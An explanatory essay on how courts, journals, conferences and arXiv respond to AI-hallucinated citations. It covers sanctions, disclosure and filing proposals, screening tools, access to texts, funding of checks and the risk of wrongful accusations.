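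Making the offender pay the other side's costs is more useful than a fine because it pays an opponent to check, though the opponent still has to collect the money. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes an October 2026 order by a New York federal judge who had already imposed sanctions that ended the case. The order required the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use. The judge noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect it themselves.

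The arrangement also assumes that the opponent checks the citations. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue.

Several people may sign the same brief. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. Sparing the local counsel seems humane, but it weakens the rule, because a signature duty should slow down local lawyers who sign at the last minute.

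### Who gets caught?

The burden falls mostly on people with few resources. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases in which a lawyer's filing contained suspected AI errors. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, 65 were solo practices and 51 had 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90 percent. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so these figures don't show that small firms are more careless. A fair comparison would need the number of filings by firms of each size.

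She left out another 160 cases involving people who represented themselves. Many of these people have no access to a legal database, so they may be unable to meet a duty to verify. A $3,000 fine may also be trivial for a large firm but ruinous for a tenant fighting an eviction.

Liu and colleagues want courts to rewrite their guides for self-represented people to explain hallucinations and possible penalties, and to include tools for checking citations. This would cost little. The December 2024 New Jersey guide they give as an example does not mention AI.

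### Disclosure rules and filed copies

Some courts also make lawyers disclose that they used AI. The federal district courts in Nebraska and Hawaii require this and a certificate that the lawyer has verified the output. Disclosure could remind lawyers to check and show judges which filings to examine first.

Ryan Walter argues in National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) that disclosure rules add almost nothing to Rule 11, because a lawyer reckless enough to file unverified cases will sign another certificate just as readily. He cites over 1,500 instances of hallucinated citations caught by courts and opponents in the United States. That is probably the worldwide total, since UNC Law Library counted 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database that same week. Walter also doesn't compare courts that have disclosure rules with courts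 that don't, so the total can't show that the rules fail.

His reasoning is still persuasive. Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads, because a judge learns little from a notice that appears on nearly every brief. Florida's Supreme Court has barred local courts from imposing such requirements, mainly because they differed from circuit to circuit. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit rescinded its own order within days, in *Admin Order 26-24* (2026).

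Walter proposes that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite in an "authentication folder". The e-filing system would compare the brief's list of authorities with the folder and reject the filing if a copy was missing. He argues that an invented case could never pass because it has no text.

*Mata v. Avianca* is a counterexample. The invented *Varghese* opinion had enough text for Judge Castel to attach a copy to his order, and a chatbot can write a much more convincing one today. To catch a forged opinion, the system would have to compare the lawyer's copy with the court's own. But a court with a complete collection could confirm that the case exists by looking it up, without needing the lawyer's copy.

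| Error in the brief | Matching filed copies to the list of authorities | Looking cases up in a complete database |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case without a text | Caught | Caught |
| Invented case with an invented text | Missed | Caught |
| Real case, false quotation | Caught only if software also searches the copies | Caught only if software also searches the opinions |
| Real case, wrong account of what it decided | Missed | Missed |
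| Real case, since overruled | Missed | Missed without a citator |

The copies would also let a judge or an opponent open the cited page at once, and a simple text search would have exposed the three false quotations in *Farris*. Supplying the copies would require somebody to find each case before filing, which may be the proposal's main benefit.

A lawyer with a subscription could check thirty cases in half an hour, at a minute each, and should have opened them anyway. Walter claims that the requirement would also be manageable without advanced research tools. This is the weakest part of his argument, because Liu and colleagues found that many opinions are available only on Westlaw or Lexis, and some on neither. A person without a subscription might have to leave out a genuine case because they couldn't get a copy.

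Automatic rejection is risky too. If the software misreads a case name on the last day for an appeal, the client could lose the right to appeal. It would be safer to accept the filing, flag the missing copy and allow a few days to supply it.

### Screening by courts, journals and conferences

Checking a document when it is filed protects everyone who later relies on it. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts run an automated check at or before filing and have clerks review what it flags. They point to Los Angeles County, where Stanford researchers and the county have introduced AI tools that screen default judgments for defects. Judges have reason to want the help. A judge in Laredo, Texas, wrote that her court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". In that case, only one authority in a lawyer's brief was real, and the other side had supplied it.

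Medical journals have begun to check citations. 林 (2026) interviewed Sabine Kleinert, deputy editor of *The Lancet*, in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*. When a paper arrives, the journal's software flags references that it can't verify in existing databases, and editors check again later. Kleinert said that the journal rejects a paper with inappropriate hallucinated citations even if the acceptance process has begun, and may contact the author's institution if the problem is widespread. She conceded that current tools can't always recognise realistic AI-generated references, and called on publishers to agree on how to handle the ones they find.

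The main difficulty for conferences is the number of submissions. Valid submissions to the main research track at NeurIPS grew from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025, according to Fortune. ACL Rolling Review (2026), which handles submissions for the main language-processing conferences, received about 17,000 in May 2026. Of these, 38 percent came from authors with no available publication record, and some were spam.

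ACL (2026) rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for that year's conference, after software flagged references and senior organisers confirmed that the cited works did not exist. Some authors may already have booked their travel. ACL's executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

The penalty was harsher before publication than after it. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024), the standing policy, applies the usual requirements for accurate citation to authors who search the literature with AI. Breaches may lead to a public correction or, rarely, a retraction. An author whose invented reference came to light a week before publication lost the paper, when a week later a correction might have been enough. Sakai and colleagues found 275 papers from 2025 alone whose invented references came to light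 only after publication.

The same question arose over the 53 NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero found fabrications. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) asks whether the conference should retract such papers or let their authors correct them. Correction seems enough for one stray reference that the argument doesn't rely on, but it isn't enough when the paper's claims depend on works that don't exist.

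### arXiv's one-year suspension

arXiv has the toughest published penalty. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computing section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Hallucinated references count, and so do leftover remarks from the chatbot. He reasoned that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper", as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports.

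Dietterich said that after the ban, authors would have to get their papers accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting them. The rule sounded milder by July, when Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, that only some will have to submit peer-reviewed work, and that the restriction typically ends after three such papers.

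arXiv generally holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. This gives each of them a reason to read the reference list, which is the best argument for joint responsibility. It also means that a doctoral student can lose a year of preprints because a colleague pasted in one bad paragraph. For collaborations of thousands, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration itself.

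Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. Staff must decide each case and answer appeals, and thousands of papers a year may qualify for it. If arXiv punishes only a few, he argues, authors have little reason to change. Anna Abalkina, the researcher who tracked hijacked journals, views the ban more favourably. She sees the main targets as paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, and points out that legitimate authors can appeal.

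Richardson's objection is fair, but a selective penalty can still deter if it is severe. An established researcher has a lot to lose from a year's absence, but a paper mill can probably find another name to submit under. The ban may therefore be least effective against the group Abalkina has in mind.

### When the gatekeeper makes the mistake

In November 2026 Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial about attacks on academic freedom from the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*. The journal's own editors had written it and could not explain how it came to include fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

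Publishers can also be slow to act. A November 2025 paper in a Springer Nature pharmacy journal cites a nonexistent *Nature* article and credits it to a cofounder of Retraction Watch. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the journal had not updated the paper. If the cofounder of a well-known watchdog can't get a correction within a year, an ordinary scholar has little chance. In court, a judge can at least order someone to respond by a given date.

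### What AI providers could do

A provider can build a check once and run it on every answer, which takes far less work than having millions of users look up references by hand. Academic search tools show that this works against invented references. Tay ran 100 references through a checker, 50 each from reports by two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. The checker matched 93, of which 14 had small errors in details such as the year. Tay examined the other seven by hand, and all were real works. With no fabrications in a sample of 100, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, but an ordinary chatbot working from memory does much worse.

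Liu and colleagues want the same protection in free chatbots, which many self-represented litigants use. They suggest that providers verify legal citations before showing them, switch to a stronger model for serious legal questions, or have the model decline to answer. Pfefferkorn adds that companies should not oversell their tools or hide their shortcomings. In her sample, 34 cases identified the AI product, and six of those involved Westlaw's tools, so the problem also affects people who use specialist legal products.

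Providers can argue that they don't know what a user will do with an answer. A student may want a quick list of leads, while a lawyer may copy the same list into a brief. This argument is a reasonable defence against liability for the brief, since the lawyer has a duty to read the cases, but it is a weak excuse for showing anyone a case that a database lookup would have exposed as fake.

Rule 11 and Florida's rule apply to the person who signs a filing, so neither penalises the company whose software invented the case. Losing customers is a bigger risk to that company. Law firms and publishers can compare products and demand test results, but people who use a free chatbot once for their own lawsuit seldom can.

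### Texts that checkers cannot open

All these checks need access to records, and support checks also need the full text. Mocan and colleagues' software obtained 90 percent of the cited works from 2020 to 2022, but only 45 percent of those from before 2015. It obtained 93 percent of works with a DOI or arXiv number and 45 percent of those without. A free checker will therefore do best on recent computer science and worst on older medicine, where a mistake may do more harm.

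Canada gives the public better access to court opinions than the United States does. CanLII, a nonprofit database, provides most of the country's opinions for free, so Canadian judges can reasonably expect even an unrepresented person to confirm that a case exists. But Liu and colleagues found that CanLII does not allow access by automated agents, so open-source checkers can't use it. Many academic publishers' websites also block automated requests for pages that a person can open.

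Publishers have a commercial reason for such restrictions. Reeves, writing about a study for British online publishers, argues that publishers lose out when people accept a plausible AI answer as "good enough", even though the publishers' articles supplied the facts. The study put the average fall in referral traffic at 7.1 percent. A publisher that gives AI companies free access to its articles may be helping them build a substitute for its own website.

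This is a good argument against systems that summarise an article so fully that nobody visits it. It is weaker against a checker that reports only whether page 208 supports a sentence, since such a checker may even send readers to the page. But the publisher can't tell from a download request which kind of system will use the article, and a company could keep a text it obtained for checking and use it for something else. To avoid this, the publisher could run the search on its own servers and return a sentence or two. The case for letting software read court opinions is much stronger, because the public has already paid the judges who wrote them.

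### Who would pay?

Citators and registries lasted because the people who needed them paid for them. Lawyers subscribed to Shepard's because missing an overruling could lose them a case. Publishers pay Crossref membership dues and a fee for each record, and in return other publishers' articles link to theirs. Canadian lawyers fund CanLII through their law societies, and everyone else can use it for free.

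An AI citation service has no such obvious customer. The readers who would benefit rarely click on a source, and the people harmed by a false citation may never have used the chatbot. AI providers are the natural ones to pay, since their products create most of the extra work. Existence checks would cost them very little. A support check by He and colleagues' method costs 1.2 cents per citation, so checking ten citations would add 12 cents to the cost of an answer. A million such answers a day would cost about $44 million a year to check.

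A company could easily recover 12 cents on a long research report for a paying customer, but perhaps not on a free answer. If providers check support only for subscribers, self-represented litigants will again get the least reliable citations. Public money or a levy on providers could pay to check free answers, at least for legal and medical questions.

Whoever pays for the checking should not control the verdicts. A company that pays for checks on its own product would want few errors reported, while a company that sells checks to publishers benefits from a high count. A service that both groups could trust would need to publish its error rates on references that neither group had chosen, and its funding could not depend on the results.

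### Accusing the wrong author

An author can lose a publication over a false flag, or a year of preprints if arXiv's staff don't catch the mistake. General-purpose models are unreliable at flagging fake references. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.2 flagged none of 3,586 genuine references in a controlled test, but wrongly flagged 1,380 of 2,889 references from published papers. This is why human confirmation matters at ICLR and ACL, even though it is slow.

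Genuine cases also vary in seriousness. Times Higher Education advises anyone who finds a suspicious citation to establish what kind of error it is before acting. Zhao and colleagues found that nonexistent references were especially common among small and early-career teams. Those authors are less likely to have a colleague to check their references, and a ban or public accusation can do more damage to a researcher with a short publication record.

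Scholars whose names appear on invented works are victims too, and they seldom find out. In March 2026 the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed Sarah Richardson to tell her that her name had been used this way. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) treats the email as an unusual courtesy.

Editors can prevent many wrongful accusations by asking the author for a copy of the flagged work before they decide. An author who has read an obscure thesis or an unindexed report can usually send it the same day. Asking for copies of only the flagged references takes far less work than Walter's plan to collect every source, and the editor can examine the copies that arrive.
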